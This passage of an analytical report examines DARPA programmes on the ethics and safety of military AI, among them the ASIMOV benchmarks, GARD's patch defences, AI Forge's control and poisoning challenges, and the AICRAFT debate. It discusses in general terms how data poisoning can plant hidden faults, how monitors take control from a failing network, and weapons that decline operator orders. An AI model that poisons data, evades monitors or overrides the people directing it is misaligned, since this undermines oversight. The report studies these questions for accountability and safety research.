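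DARPA also suggests that the tools for grading a classifier might one day apply to ethics. An ethical false positive would presumably be an attack the machine should not have made, and a false negative would be a failure to attack when it should have. A drone that never fired would have no false positives. But people disagree about whether a particular failure to attack is an error or commendable restraint, so this method needs agreed answers too.

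A good benchmark's scores should sometimes change when a scenario is varied slightly. One of DARPA's examples of a minor variation is simulating the same scene for radar instead of a camera. A red cross painted on a truck can show up on camera but not on radar. A drone that fires at the truck has behaved much worse if it could see the cross, so the two cases should get different scores.

High targets can also hide rare failures. If 50 of 1,000 cases involved soldiers trying to surrender, a benchmark could measure none of them and still reach 95% Coverage. Compactness adds to the danger because it rewards teams for dropping inputs. Military testers understandably want a benchmark that needs less data, but an input that matters only when somebody surrenders will rarely change the total, so teams may drop it.

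The Coverage targets are also inconsistent. The compact version has to keep 90% of the Coverage achieved in Phase I, so a team that barely met the Phase I target of 80% would need only 72%, although the Phase II target is 95%. DARPA planned to refine the mathematics during Phase I, so it may have resolved this.

### A drone that found its targets and ignored the bystanders

The most complete published result comes from the team led by Kitware, the software company that also worked on In the Moment. In *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), the team broke the five principles into 43 key attributes, 121 values, actions and behaviours, and 135 observables. They then tested a simulated quadcopter that had to search an area and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They generated 215 versions of the scene, differing in features such as the direction of approach, how well the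 target was hidden, and how many civilians were present and how close they were.

The drone could tell enemy vehicles and people from civilian ones and usually completed the mission, but it often marked targets that were close to bystanders, even in the easier scenes. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

This counts in ASIMOV's favour, since a test of mission success alone would have passed the drone. The drone could identify bystanders but marked the targets beside them anyway, which shows that a system can recognise a possible wrong without holding back from it. The failure isn't very surprising, because the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for marking a target all concern how sure the drone is of its identification, not who is standing nearby. A drone whose designers had tried to protect bystanders and partly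 succeeded would be a harder test of the benchmark.

The scoring system has some odd effects. Each observable gets an ethical difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the scene and not on the drone. In the published example of spotting vehicles from the air, the team rates the time of day, rain, fog and altitude on the same scale and takes the lowest rating as the difficulty. Suppose it is five hours from solar noon, with rain at level 1, fog at level 2 and the drone at 3,000 metres. The rain has the lowest rating, 20, so the difficulty is 20.

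This rule is cautious because it gives a successful drone credit only for the easiest feature of the scene. But when there is no rain, the difficulty is 10 no matter how thick the fog is, so a drone that finds a truck in dense fog gets the same credit as one that finds it in bright sunshine.

The four factors also make it harder to see rather than harder to know what is right. DARPA said in the solicitation that it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethics, not how well they detect objects. Weather does matter morally, since a machine that can't see properly should hold back, but an enemy commander at a wedding on a clear day is a harder moral case than a tank in fog. Users can choose other factors, and the main experiment did vary the number of civilians and their distance.

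A machine's score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the observables it passed. The team also reports a "confidence", which is the share of observables the machine passed. The table is based on an example from the paper.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observable with difficulty 30 | Passed | Failed |
| Observable with difficulty 50 | Passed | Passed |
| Observable with difficulty 80 | Passed | Passed |
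| Score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 67% |

The machine raised its score from 30 to 50 by failing the easiest observable. Its average over the two runs is 40, with a confidence of about 83%. A machine that passed every observable in both runs would have scored 30, with a confidence of 100%. A buyer who asked only for a score of at least 40 would accept the machine that failed an observable and reject the one that passed them all.

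Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately. It works as long as everyone reads both numbers together, but expecting that seems optimistic if the military uses the scale as widely as technology readiness levels, as DARPA would like.

The team can also replace the drone's vision with perfect information from the simulator, to separate mistakes in seeing from mistakes in reasoning. This is useful because Arkin's governor depended completely on correct identification, which his simulator supplied. Diller and colleagues say they cannot measure some safety properties in simulation, such as whether a physical kill switch works or whether the hardware resists tampering. Breaking down the principles was also laborious and required people who knew both robotics and the military task.

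### Tests without right answers

Saab, another ASIMOV contractor, works with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a framework that Saab calls RESPECT. In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) used DARPA funding to develop a way to choose which scenarios to test when each test is expensive. They accept that subjective ethical judgements have no true answers to check against, so their method learns what a particular stakeholder prefers.

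Their program uses two statistical models. One predicts the measurable results of a scenario, such as cost or fire damage. The other predicts how much the stakeholder would like those results, and it learns by asking which of two outcomes is better. To pick the next scenario, the program adds up three quantities:

- how much the test would teach it about the measurable results
- how much it would learn about the stakeholder's preferences
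- how highly it expects the stakeholder to rate the outcome.

Parashar and colleagues report that this found up to twice as many of the best test cases as rival methods did.

The stakeholder in the main experiments was a language model, GPT-4o, following written instructions. In a test on electricity grids, the instructions were to favour under-served areas, then low cost, and to ignore everything else. Since no true score existed, the researchers wrote one by hand:

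Score = priority for under-served areas − 0.5 × cost

Parashar and colleagues compared two stakeholders. The program's best scenario for one gave high priority to under-served areas and had a high cost. For the other, who cared mainly about cost, the best scenario had a low cost and gave those areas low priority. The method adapts to the stakeholder, as its designers intended, and would presumably adapt just as well to a commander who cared little about bystanders. The researchers assume that people report their preferences honestly and don't change them, and they take no position on whether any ethical criterion is correct. Their test cases were all civilian and included firefighting drones, traffic routes and the grids.

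In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales, a third contractor, studied how to weigh ethical considerations against each other during thousands of simulated decisions. It is unclear whether ASIMOV paid for this work. They assume that good measures of harm already exist and that the decision maker has approved them. A computer then sets the weights, with no human involved until a commander chooses among the final options.

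They argue that a measure should get more weight if it helps to tell situations apart. If casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little, so they should get less weight. This makes sense for choosing from a fixed list, because a harm that every option shares can't help anyone choose between them. But a person with a conscience might reject every option because each would kill a lot of people, and this scheme leaves that decision to the commander.

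### Could a machine score well by refusing an order?

DARPA defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide military personnel during operations. It limits the benchmark to doctrine, humanitarian law, rules of engagement and ethical standards that can be listed. Following the commander's intent is "a key facet" of the programme. DARPA says some of its recent programmes performed better when their designers explicitly built in military values, but it doesn't name those programmes.

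Suppose a commander orders a strike on a radar truck beside a clinic that is on the no-strike list. Drone A fires, so it passes on commander's intent but fails on the no-strike list and on collateral damage. Drone B holds its fire and gets the opposite results. B scores higher if the three observables count equally, but A scores higher if commander's intent outweighs the other two combined. DARPA left the weights to the teams, so their choice could determine whether the same refusal was rated good or bad.

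Even with equal weights, B loses a mark for disobeying. Designers could avoid this by assuming that no commander intends anything unlawful, in which case B served the commander's real purpose. The assumption is reasonable, because armies generally presume that orders are lawful. A simpler solution would be to make "refused an unlawful order" a separate observable, but DARPA's examples don't include it.

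Lawful orders are harder. Suppose the law permits a strike that will probably kill four people living next to the radar, but the truck is likely to move somewhere emptier within an hour. A drone might get credit for noticing that waiting is an alternative, since DARPA suggests recording whether one was available. But if the commander wants the radar destroyed now and the expected deaths are within the limit, there is little reason for a benchmark built on military values to reward waiting.

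The main outside influence is the programme's ELSI advisory group. DARPA wanted it to provide "diversity of thought outside military operational values". Its members help define test conditions, judge whether simulated scenes are ethically realistic, and review how the software performed. DARPA promised to consider their input but gave them no veto over the scores. The solicitation also allowed teams to propose ethical principles beyond the Pentagon's five, so a team could propose one based on avoiding harm.

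Diller and colleagues at Kitware tend to favour the user. They criticise existing guardrails for often blocking unsafe behaviour without giving the user an override or a reason, and they want to know whether a system meets ethical and mission requirements "as expressed and implied by the operator". Giving a reason is clearly useful, but an override is more problematic because the operator might be the person whose order the machine should refuse.

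Other benchmarks focus on harm instead. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests whether language models avoid the worst violations of norms in a simulated military crisis, and measures legal risk and moral harm. A very obedient model could score very low on such a test.

A standard tied to military rules also changes when the rules do. DARPA's solicitation refers to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently dropped a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the benchmark followed such a change, a weapon could be rated more ethical without any change to its software.

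### Contractors, critics and the manager's doubts

The seven teams are CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. CoVar's framework, GEARS, represents ethical scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. CoVar's chief technology officer, Pete Torrione, told Duality AI, a partner on the project, that the team was defining "a new mathematics of ethics". Duality's simulator, Falcon, also ran the tests for *REBAR*, so at least two of the seven teams would share any flaws in its simulated world. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* lists the Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate as a contact for CoVar's contract, which suggests that people who develop weapons are following the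 work.

The Australian project is called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". According to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, Deane-Peter Baker leads a team that includes engineers, psychologists and lawyers from his university and Arizona State University. He complained that international debate about such weapons had stayed general, and said he wanted to evaluate particular systems. This is a fair point in ASIMOV's favour, because a commander can't learn from a general argument about autonomous weapons that one drone tends to mark targets beside bystanders.

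The choice of contractors drew some of the sharpest criticism. In December 2024 The New Republic quoted a philosopher from a rejected team, who compared the award to "an Onion headline" because RTX, formerly Raytheon, would be working out the ethics of weapons it was going to make. The magazine asked Peter Asaro, vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons. He replied, "I mean, they do anyway."

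Lockheed Martin and RTX have a conflict of interest because they help define readiness levels that their own products may one day have to meet, and both would benefit from levels that are easy to reach. DARPA's main protection is the government team, which tests the benchmarks independently and can supply its own scenarios. DARPA could also drop teams, or parts of their work, after the first phase.

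The magazine was less convincing when it suggested that splitting the money among several teams was a sign that DARPA's leaders may regard the research as a dead end. DARPA had said in the solicitation that it expected to make multiple awards, and it often funds rival teams, as it did with the four companies in its urban drone programme.

Asaro also objected to measuring ethics. He said that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them, and that ethics "isn't quantitative". This is a strong argument against calling a machine ethical because it scored 80, but a weaker one against counting how often a drone marks a target next to a bystander, since that count is useful whether or not the drone has moral character.

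Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who had applied for the contract, worried that soldiers would excuse a killing by saying the computer told them to do it. A high readiness level might make this worse by giving them a certificate to cite. Diller and colleagues hope the score will instead be evidence against a commander who has read that a drone is unsafe around civilians and sends it into a town anyway. Which happens will depend on whether commanders see the scores and investigators use them.

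The New Republic also asked whether a weapon with a conscience would eventually stop obeying orders. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, described an early step towards such a weapon, in which a machine recognises that it could have done something else and then evaluates whether it should. She said the number of possibilities to consider grows very quickly. ASIMOV doesn't build such machines, so it can't answer the magazine's question, but its benchmark will affect whether a weapon is scored favourably for disobeying.

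"We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," DARPA's programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said when DARPA announced the contracts. He called the work "wildly aspirational" but hoped it would at least help researchers refine their goals and find the next questions to ask. Rebecca Crootof, DARPA's visiting scholar, told the magazine that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

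A clear negative answer would be useful, but DARPA's three metrics are not designed to produce one. A team could reach 95% for both Coverage and Repeatability using answers its own advisers supplied, without showing that those answers were right.

### Whether the second phase went ahead

DARPA planned two 12-month phases and could decline the second. It announced the contracts in December 2024, so the full programme would end around the end of 2026. Public evidence does not clearly show whether DARPA went ahead with the second phase. In January 2026 its programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, gave no results and did not mention a second phase.

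The papers don't show whether a second phase went ahead either. *SEED-SET* and *REBAR* came out in March and May 2026, when that phase would have been under way, but researchers often publish after their funding ends. DARPA had suggested collecting field data in the second phase to compare the simulated scenes with readings from real sensors, but the *REBAR* experiment used only simulation.

DARPA said in 2024 that the work would be public and that it intended to open the eventual tools to the world. Its earlier solicitation, however, said it expected to require contractors to get its permission before publishing any results. The two statements are compatible, but they leave DARPA in control of what outsiders learn. DARPA did let Kitware's team publish the drone's failure, but that result suggests the benchmark is useful. Low figures for Coverage or Repeatability would embarrass the programme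 more. *REBAR* gives no figures for any of the three metrics, so outsiders can't tell from the paper whether Kitware's benchmark met even the first-phase targets of 80% and 68%.

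## Research on explanation, robustness and control of AI systems

Few DARPA programmes mention ethics as openly as ASIMOV does, but the agency has funded a good deal of safety research under other names, such as explanation, assurance and robustness. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports more than 30 programmes on AI techniques, including explanation and assurance. It describes a newer initiative, AI Forward, as a push for trustworthy systems, starting with technology that "reliably operates" and "interacts appropriately with people".

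Safety in this sense mostly means that a system does what its users expect, even in bad conditions or when an enemy interferes. This covers five of the nine properties one might look for in an armed machine: intelligibility, reliability in new conditions, resistance to attack, being stoppable, and following the commander's intent. It does not address who gets hurt when the system works as expected.

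### Whether explanations helped people decide

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021. A machine-learning system may label a photograph correctly without anyone knowing why, but an intelligence analyst who has to act on the label needs to know when to doubt it. DARPA paid 11 teams to build systems that explained their output, and another team to study the psychology of explanation.

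The teams tested the explanations on people. Typically, one group saw only the machine's answer and another also saw an explanation. Researchers then compared how well each group did the task, how well they could predict what the machine would do, and how much they trusted it. About 12,700 people took part during the programme, most of them online and unsupervised.

Oregon State University ran an experiment in which 124 people watched a program play a simple strategy game. Some saw a heat map of the parts of the screen that influenced the program, some saw bars showing the program's predicted reward for each move, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither. They also found the task much more tiring, and in some situations they were worse than everybody else at predicting the program's next move.

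Dave Gunning and Matt Turek, who managed XAI in turn, reviewed the program with two colleagues in 2021 and reported similarly mixed results. People preferred systems that provided explanations. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most useful when the system was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse.

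So explanations sometimes improved decisions and sometimes didn't, and they could also do harm. Suppose a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100. An analyst who always accepts its answer will be right 90 times. If explanations lead her to catch four of the ten errors but also to reject six correct answers, she will be right only 88 times. She may well feel more confident anyway, so the fact that she likes an explanation is poor evidence that it improves her decisions.

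### Proving that a learning system is safe

In 2017, a year after the XAI call, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, which dealt with vehicles and aircraft whose controls include a neural network. Engineers certify ordinary flight software by checking it against written requirements. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so an inspector cannot match a line of code to a requirement.

Some teams tackled this with mathematical proof. Instead of trying inputs one at a time, a verification program takes a whole range of inputs and works out every output the network could produce. Take a single unit of a network with two inputs, a and b:

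y = max(0, 2a − b)

If a lies between 1 and 2, and b between 0 and 1, then y can't be lower than 1 or higher than 4. If y is dangerous only at 5 or above, the unit is safe for every input in those ranges, including those nobody tested. Real networks chain together thousands of such units, so the program must either do an enormous amount of calculation or use a looser estimate of the range, which may fail to show that a safe network is safe. Researchers at Vanderbilt University applied this kind of analysis to networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft and for a car's cruise control. These networks have only a few inputs, such as distance and speed.

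Camera-based systems are much harder, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian, so the programme relied more on monitors that run alongside the network. In a demonstration led by Collins Aerospace, a neural network used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. Separate software monitored the network for signs of failure and could take control from it. The aircraft stayed safe even though the network had defects.

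Arkin's ethical governor has much the same structure. But instruments can check whether an aircraft is within a set distance of the centreline, and no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. A proof covers only the property that someone has been able to state, for the inputs they thought to include, so Assured Autonomy gave the military better tools for keeping an aircraft on a taxiway than for preventing a missile strike on a wedding.

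### Defending against deception

DARPA started its programme on deceptive inputs, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. By then researchers had shown that small changes to a picture, or a printed patch placed in a scene, could make a network mistake one object for another. Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, claimed that less than 1% of the money going into AI addressed such weaknesses (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*).

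One defence that came out of this funding, from the University of Maryland, shows how a guarantee against a patch can work. The software cuts the picture into overlapping vertical bands and classifies each band separately, and the bands then vote. A patch can touch only a few bands, so it can corrupt only a few votes. If the patch is m pixels wide and each band is s pixels wide, the patch reaches at most m + s − 1 bands. Each corrupted band can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so the result is safe if

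lead > 2(m + s − 1)

For a picture 32 pixels wide with 32 bands, each 4 pixels wide, the top label must lead by more than 16 bands to guarantee that a 5-pixel patch cannot change the answer. If 25 bands are classified as "truck" and 7 as "car", the lead is 18, so the answer stays "truck" wherever the attacker puts the patch.

On a standard set of tiny pictures, the method guaranteed the right answer for about 58%, compared with about 30% for the best earlier method. The guarantee held only for patches up to the stated size. Without any attack, the method was right about 84% of the time.

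GARD's more lasting product was probably its test software, which lets engineers attack their own systems. Such testing matters because defences often fail against an attacker who has studied them. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues, working outside the programme, broke 13 published defences by tailoring their attacks to each one. DARPA gave GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2024.

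(The office has since changed its name. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* traces this to an order that President Trump signed in September 2026, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

A system that resists deception protects civilians if an enemy tries to make a school bus look like a tank, but it is just as effective against a family that paints a pattern on its roof to hide from drones.

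### Three newer programmes

DARPA now has several successors to this work. One of them, AI Quantified (AIQ), seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and can't do. Its premise is that ordinary tests check single cases and provide little evidence about the cases in between.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) addresses the same problem as GARD, but under conditions closer to those of the battlefield. It funds a "red team", a group of friendly attackers who try to break military AI systems.

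CLARA combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that a system's answer comes with steps that a person or another program can check. This makes it the closest of the three to the logic-based work of Arkin and of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, though its aim is assurance rather than morality.

DARPA opened AIQ to bids in 2024, SABER in 2025 and CLARA in 2026, so all three were probably still running in late 2026. Their progress is unclear.

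### AI Forge and its fifteen challenges

DARPA's broadest safety effort is AI Forge, which it runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American computer science, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government body that tests commercial AI models. AI Forge began when the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Most DARPA programmes start with a manager's idea instead.

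DARPA's *AI Forge*, the research agenda published in June 2026, divides these subjects into 15 challenges, five for each.

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. Many current methods show only that some feature of the input mattered. DARPA wants to know which mechanisms inside the model caused a decision and how they will behave under stress. It also wants methods for tracing a failure back through a long series of interactions, and for checking scientific results from systems whose knowledge exceeds that of experts. DARPA warns that software that writes explanations automatically may produce fluent but untrue accounts, and that people may trust them too much, a concern consistent with XAI's experiments.

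Research on adversarial robustness continues the work of GARD. The attacker may now be another AI system that sends thousands of probes a second to find a weakness. It may also poison the data a model learns from, and DARPA notes that even a small, fixed number of doctored files can plant a hidden fault. Other challenges concern groups of AI agents in which the enemy has taken over some members, and agreed ways to measure robustness to these attacks.

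DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". People should be able to state a goal, keep the system within limits, notice when it departs from what they wanted and correct it quickly. The system should also recognise when it can't handle a situation and ask for help. DARPA gives two familiar reasons why this can fail. Designers may have set a goal that didn't capture what they meant, or the system may have learned something that worked in training but goes badly wrong elsewhere.

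These 15 challenges cover the same properties as DARPA's earlier safety research, but in much more depth. None is about lawful targeting, proportionate force or refusing an unlawful order. Accidentally starting or widening a conflict would presumably count as unintended behaviour, but no challenge is devoted to it.

In the agenda, DARPA spells out a trade-off that usually stays implicit. Systems that go on learning after deployment can adapt quickly, but an enemy can also corrupt them little by little. DARPA holds that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A university team can work on making the technique safer, but DARPA has already settled whether a weapon should use it at all. Widder and colleagues found the same pattern in older calls, in which the Pentagon praised a method and then asked for help with its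 flaws.

### Who agreed on the list, and why

DARPA drew up the challenges after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA says the participants reached consensus. The agenda doesn't name the companies or list any university, humanitarian organisation or military lawyer among those present, though some of the officials may have had legal training. People who build AI and people who want to use it would naturally agree that it should be understandable, controllable and hard to hack. They might have disagreed about whether it should refuse orders, and seeking consensus tends to exclude such subjects.

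DARPA's official reason for AI Forge is a market failure. Military systems have to work where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise them and pass strict certification. DARPA says industry underfunds work on these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, wrote on a slide for a conference of dialogue researchers that "the market will not solve this organically" (*Frontier AI for National Security*, 2026). In DARPA's launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), he adds that some work needs both the computing power of AI companies and the deep research done at universities.

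DARPA gives no spending figures for its claim about underfunding, and the claim is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Keeping an agent from leaking secrets between levels of classification is a government problem. But banks also want agents that stay within set limits, and an AI company whose agents exceed them will soon get complaints from customers. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to work on interpretability and control, and several already do. They may have no reason, though, to meet the standard of evidence that a military certifier would want.

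The argument applies more strongly to a property that AI Forge leaves out, the ability to refuse unlawful orders. A machine with this ability has little commercial payoff and no obvious military buyer, so if market neglect is a good reason for public funding, research on refusal should be among the highest priorities.

### What AI Forge has funded

DARPA began with a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which asked universities what they could do. It describes university projects lasting up to a year and costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more each. DARPA expected to fund several a year. It later reported nearly 130 responses on its programme page, *AI Forge*.

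*About AI Forge*, from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, explains how the selection works. Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, publishes each call and handles the contracts. A university may submit one five-page abstract on one of the challenges. A governing council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-leader, picks the best abstracts, hears the teams' pitches and chooses the winners. The winners have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results. In the first cycle, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, plus computing and access to AI models.

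A researcher with an idea about refusal would have to present it as an answer to one of the published challenges and compete with colleagues for the university's only slot. Fitting the idea to a challenge might be possible. For instance, a proposal on systems that defer to a person when they are unsure could cover uncertainty about whether a target is lawful.

In late August 2026, GovSignals' *AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results, and showed the first cycle as closed to applicants. In November, GovSignals showed a revised agenda for a second cycle, with nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth subject, assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. Public evidence doesn't show whether any university had received money by then. AI Forge had therefore shown what DARPA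 wanted from safety research before there was evidence of what it could achieve.

In Marge's diagram of the programme, the companies advise on the science and contribute computing power and credits for their models. The diagram lists intellectual property, early software and a pool of talent as benefits to them. DARPA also promises them more credibility in national security and a chance to help shape how future AI systems are verified. Like the contractors in ASIMOV, these companies will have helped design tests that they may later have to pass.

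CAISI is the partner best placed to act as a counterweight to DARPA and the companies, but it is in poor shape. It is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. These problems may not affect how AI Forge picks its projects, but they leave DARPA and the companies with more influence.

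### AICRAFT and its two-week sprints

DARPA also sought out alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Until recently, these researchers got most of their funding from AI companies and private donors. In early 2026 AE Studio, a software company, invited them to apply to AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent), a small exploratory project with DARPA funding.

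AE Studio thought that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, while the United States has plenty of ordinary machine-learning engineers. It would pick six researchers and lend each a managed team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would receive a $1,000 stipend for supplying a hypothesis and about four hours of attention, and each team would put in at least 60 hours. At that minimum, the six pilots would total about nine weeks' work for one engineer. The most promising pilot might then get another three months.

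The design suits the kind of ideas AE Studio asked for, which were risky ones that no other funder would fund. Applicants had to describe a hypothesis in control, alignment or interpretability and say what sign of success they would look for after two weeks. That favours questions that can be answered quickly. An engineer can find out in two weeks whether a training trick makes a model follow instructions more closely, but can hardly find out in that time whether a model will behave well in a war.

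Applications closed on 27 March 2026, and AE Studio planned to choose the six by late April. It promised each researcher a final report. No results appear to be public, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the sprints worked. One prospective applicant asked who would own the code and what publishing the findings would require, both reasonable questions about any defence contract.

### Whether to take the money

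AICRAFT set off an argument among alignment researchers about whether anyone who cares about AI safety should help a military with it.

Opponents regard armed forces as about the worst possible users of powerful AI, because they build dangerous things on purpose. They argue that a weapon's owners will hesitate to use it if it is unpredictable, and that alignment research removes this hesitation without changing the weapon's purpose. One opponent pointed to American military action in Iran and Venezuela, which they considered illegal, and argued that a machine aligned with such an organisation would need firm moral principles of its own, including respect for the law.

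Supporters reply that the Pentagon will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, and that if those researchers stay away, less capable people will do the work and the systems will be less safe. They add that the military has unusually good reasons to want reliable AI, and the budget to pay for it.

The opponents' account of how the harm would come about is sound, and DARPA's own documents support it. AI Forge's stated hypothesis is that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The people who forwarded Marge's open letter about the programme, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (2026), to alignment researchers called AI Forge a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military applications. Because the work is meant to increase the use of AI, any estimate of its effects has to include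 that increase.

A simple calculation shows why it matters:

accidents = number of missions × failure rate

Suppose a drone fails on 2% of missions and an army flies 100 missions, resulting in two accidents. Research then cuts the failure rate to 1%, and the army, now more confident, flies 300 missions, resulting in three accidents. The research reduces accidents only if the number of missions less than doubles. These figures also leave out the people the army kills on purpose or as an accepted side effect, and their number would tend to rise with each successful mission.

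But the opponents assume that an army will hold back from using a machine it cannot trust, which is doubtful. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon's renamed AI office aims to create an "SI-First" military and planned to add new models to a system introduced only in December 2025. Those are mostly office tools, not weapons, but an organisation adopting AI this quickly may not wait for alignment researchers to finish. If the army would run 300 missions either way, halving a 2% failure rate would prevent three accidents.

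The supporters also make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They argue that the military will pay for alignment because it can't field systems that behave unpredictably, but also that it will field such systems anyway if alignment researchers refuse to help. If the first claim is true, refusing would delay deployment, as the opponents hope. If the second is true, the military wants reliability less than the supporters say. The best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish between faults that show up in testing and faults that don't. An army will reject a drone that crashes on the range, but it may buy one that works until an enemy jams its radio, so research that exposes hidden faults would make a difference.

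Both sides probably overrate what one researcher's decision would change. With 129 institutions signed up to AI Forge, someone else will take most places that an academic turns down on principle. This equally weakens the claims that refusing makes deployed systems less safe and that it keeps dangerous systems out of use. A boycott would have little effect in either direction unless it included most of the few people with rare skills.

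Supporters also stressed that AICRAFT was in the basic research budget category, like an NSF grant. It was, but many Pentagon calls for basic research have military aims. Openness is a better argument in their favour, because AI Forge expects projects to release their results under permissive open-source licences. A method for finding hidden faults could therefore also help hospitals and other armies.

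Arkin's governor and the program for double effect were technical proposals, if small ones, so one supporter went too far in dismissing the demand for moral principles as only a wish. Nobody has shown how to build moral rules securely into a large neural network, but that is a research problem like the ones DARPA is asking universities to solve.

Taking part in military AI research is much easier to defend when the work produces tests that can show a commander a system is unsafe than when it makes an unreliable system just reliable enough to deploy. Such tests may stop the commander from using the system, while most of the benefit of making it more reliable depends on what its owner wants to do with it.

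### Executing intent and avoiding harm

DARPA defines control as executing human intent, and how much this matters depends on what the human intends. If an operator intends a drone to strike a clinic, a drone under control in this sense would carry out the strike.

| | The drone follows intent | The drone departs from intent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator wants to spare the clinic | It holds fire | It may hit the clinic by mistake |
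| The operator wants to hit the clinic | It hits the clinic | It may miss, hit something else or, if somebody designed it to, refuse |

Control research tries to move machines from the right-hand column to the left. In the first row this saves lives, because executing intent also means avoiding harm. Many wartime tragedies belong in that row. Nobody intended to kill civilians in the Uruzgan air strike, and a machine that detected its own uncertainty and prompted a second look might have served its commander better and spared the civilians.

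In the second row, better control makes things worse. The table also leaves out the many cases in between, in which the operator doesn't want to kill anyone near the target but accepts that it will happen. A well-controlled drone would carry out that decision exactly, whether the operator had set the limit at no deaths or at 20.

DARPA didn't invent this way of defining the problem, and civilian funders also use it. Schmidt Sciences, a private research funder, describes the typical AI failure as a system that does well in training and then "diverge[s] from intent when conditions change". The charge that DARPA studies obedience instead of harm therefore applies to much of the civilian field. However, a company that runs a public chatbot expects some users to want terrible things and trains the model to refuse them, whereas the Pentagon naturally regards its own officers as legitimate users.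 AI companies and the Pentagon have disagreed over such limits on what models will do.

DARPA's control research could still help achieve what its critics want. A mechanism that keeps an agent within authorised bounds works whatever the bounds are, and they could include a no-strike list or a ban on attacking the wounded. Arkin's governor needed such a mechanism. But whoever sets the bounds can usually widen them. The revised agenda includes the question of how to "maintain effective authority over agents as mission objectives change", and an officer who wants to hit the clinic could describe that as a change of objective.

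A machine that kept to the law against its operator's wishes would have to resist some instructions, which control researchers try to prevent, but it would not have to resist an order to stop. A drone could obey every command to hold fire, from anyone with authority over it, and still decline some commands to attack. It would remain stoppable at all times, and no error in its judgement about the law could cause it to fire. It might fail to fire when it should, and a commander under attack would have good reason to resent that. Neither version of AI Forge's agenda includes building such a machine among its challenges.

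## Pentagon rules that create or remove demand for ethics research

AI Forge began with a White House order, and the five principles behind ASIMOV came from Pentagon policy. In both cases, an official document gave someone in government a reason to want the results before DARPA paid for the work.

Pentagon rules can create demand for research. If a weapon can't enter service until its makers show that it stays within set limits, someone has to develop a method for showing it. If the Pentagon later drops the rule, or cuts the office that applies it, fewer people will have a reason to use the method, even if it works just as well.

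### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the first version aimed to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", meaning attacks that nobody on the American side intended.

The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires designers to make sure that commanders can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon.

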